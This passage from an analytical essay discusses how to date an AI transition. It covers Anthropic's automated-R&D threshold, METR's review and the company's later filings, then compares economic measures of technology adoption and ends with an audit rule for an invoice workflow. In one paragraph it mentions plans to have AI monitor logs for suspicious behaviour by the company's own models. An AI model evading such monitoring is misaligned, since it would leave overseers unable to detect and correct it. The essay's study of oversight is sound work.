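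Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so one year at double the rate must bring the same.

This is a far higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach 81-fold overall, which is three years' worth of improvement in one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Progress in algorithms then grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace of that progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that the real requirement today is around tenfold, because the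 easier ideas are found first. If AI only doubled researchers' output, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall capabilities about 1.2 times as fast. A company that treated doubled productivity as the threshold would therefore declare a transition much too early.

In its August risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July, Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied 1.97.

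METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

The two verdicts are closer than they sound. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's statement that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of a crossing can truthfully call it both unlikely and plausible. Anthropic gave its best guess, while METR asked whether a crossing was a serious possibility. METR's question is better for an early warning, because waiting until a crossing is more likely than not could leave too little time to prepare.

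Part of the uncertainty is what to compare the current pace with. Suppose the fastest period without significant help from AI was 1.2 times as fast as the average. If progress is now twice as fast as the average, it is only about 1.7 times as fast as in that period, which doesn't meet the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025, but also believed that its models were a key reason the faster trend had continued. The policy is unclear about how to treat an acceleration that began for one reason and continued for another.

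The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider who sees only released models would tend to date the transition later.

Anthropic changed its verdict on whether it had met the threshold in November. In a stock market filing on 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. In its document for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic still judged that this model had not met the threshold, though with uncertainty. A day later, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what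 it expected from future models.

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other about the company's progress. The word "expect" in the policy also lets Anthropic act before the evidence is complete. That is useful because, as the company says, much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A benchmark score, for example, reflects research done months earlier. But Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR's redacted assessment doesn't provide these details either, so readers can't check the forecast behind the new verdict.

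If Anthropic decides that the threshold has been reached, it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, including by its own models. It also plans ambitious security research, more thorough tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic both decides whether these plans apply and would have to pay for them.

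### Dating a change across an economy

Economists have faced the same problem with earlier technologies. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) dates the start of an era to when the technology reaches 1% of use in the median sector, which puts the start of electrification in the United States at 1894. Electric motors did not supply half of the mechanical power in US factories until around 1920, and *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) places the large gains in factory productivity in the 1920s. The choice of criterion can therefore change the date of the transition by about a quarter of a century.

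Some proposals instead define the AI transition by capability. *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures the time between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could perform all of them, weighting the tasks by their economic value in 2020. This approach doesn't require waiting for firms to adopt the technology, but it could date the transition to a year when people still approved nearly every decision.

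Dating the transition by the share of transactions made without human approval would measure delegation directly. Payments are the easiest transactions to count, but many already went through without individual approval before AI agents existed. Direct debits alone make up about a tenth of UK payments. The count would have to include only payments where an agent chose what to buy or whom to pay, and few payment records show this.

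The share of *decisions* is even harder to measure, because there is no agreed list of an economy's decisions. Counting only high-stakes decisions makes the task far more manageable. Chan and colleagues propose confidential reports to governments that could cover AI's part in such decisions, though their proposal applies only to AI development and sets no threshold for a transition. A government could similarly track one kind of decision in each industry, such as loan refusals in banking, and publish the share that no person reviewed.

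Official business surveys have large samples and repeat their questions, so they are good at showing how AI use spreads between industries and between small and large firms. In Eurostat's survey, 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. But a firm counts as a user whether its agent recommends payments or makes them. Eurostat also asks about types of AI, but one of its categories combines automating workflows with assisting in decisions, so that category can't be used to tell whether a firm has moved from one to the other.

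Changes to a survey's wording can also look like changes in the economy. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey originally asked whether a firm had used AI in producing goods or services over the previous two weeks. In late 2025 the Bureau widened the question to any business function, and the reported share of users rose from roughly 10% to more than 15%. Anyone using 15% as the threshold would have mistaken the change in wording for the transition.

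The adoption rate also depends on whether firms are counted equally or weighted by their number of workers. If 99 small firms don't use AI and one bank that employs half of all workers does, 1% of firms use AI but 50% of workers work for a firm that does. Neither figure measures how much of the bank's work the AI does.

A more useful survey would include a question about a specific action, such as "In the last two weeks, did software pay any supplier without a person approving that payment?" A follow-up question could measure the share of payments made this way. Some firms would still answer wrongly, as the UK regulator's findings on recruitment software suggest, so the statistics office should compare a sample of answers with the firms' logs.

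### Fixing the criterion, the unit and the judge

A company that chooses its criterion after seeing the figures can pick almost any date. In the invoice example, a manager who wanted credit for early automation could choose May, and one who wanted to hide the clerk's poor catch rate could choose August. The company should therefore write down the criterion, including the level of certainty it requires, before the change begins. It should list "probably crossed" and "plausibly crossed" separately if they trigger different actions.

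The unit being assessed needs to be chosen with the same care. In its November statements, Anthropic gave different answers for a model and for the company as a whole, and the answer for the invoice workflow could differ between payments and changes of bank details. The company running that workflow also has to decide how to treat missing data. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low but thought the evidence was inadequate to establish this, so a correct conclusion doesn't prove that the method was sound.

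Criteria sometimes have to change. In 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, the lower of which was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. Its current policy has no such level, although the company acknowledges in it that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. When a company revises its criterion, it should apply the old and new versions to the same months and publish the transition date that results from each.

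The judge should be someone who gains nothing from either answer, with access to the full records. The judge also needs permission to announce a date after the event. The US committee that dates recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. Waiting a year let it use better data without moving the start of the recession. The invoice company can't wait that long to protect its money, so it needs an early warning as well as a final date. Its register might read:

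Routine payments count as having left the approval stage from the first month in which either payments go through unless the clerk objects, or the clerk stops fewer than half of the errors planted as a test. Internal audit decides within ten working days and treats invoices with no viewing record as unread. If the 95% interval for the share of planted errors the clerk stops includes half, audit reports a possible transition and tests the clerk with another 150 planted errors.

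Under that rule, 12 errors stopped out of 50 would be enough to decide the question in March. If 22 were stopped, the interval would run from about 31% to 58%, so audit would issue a warning and run the larger test.
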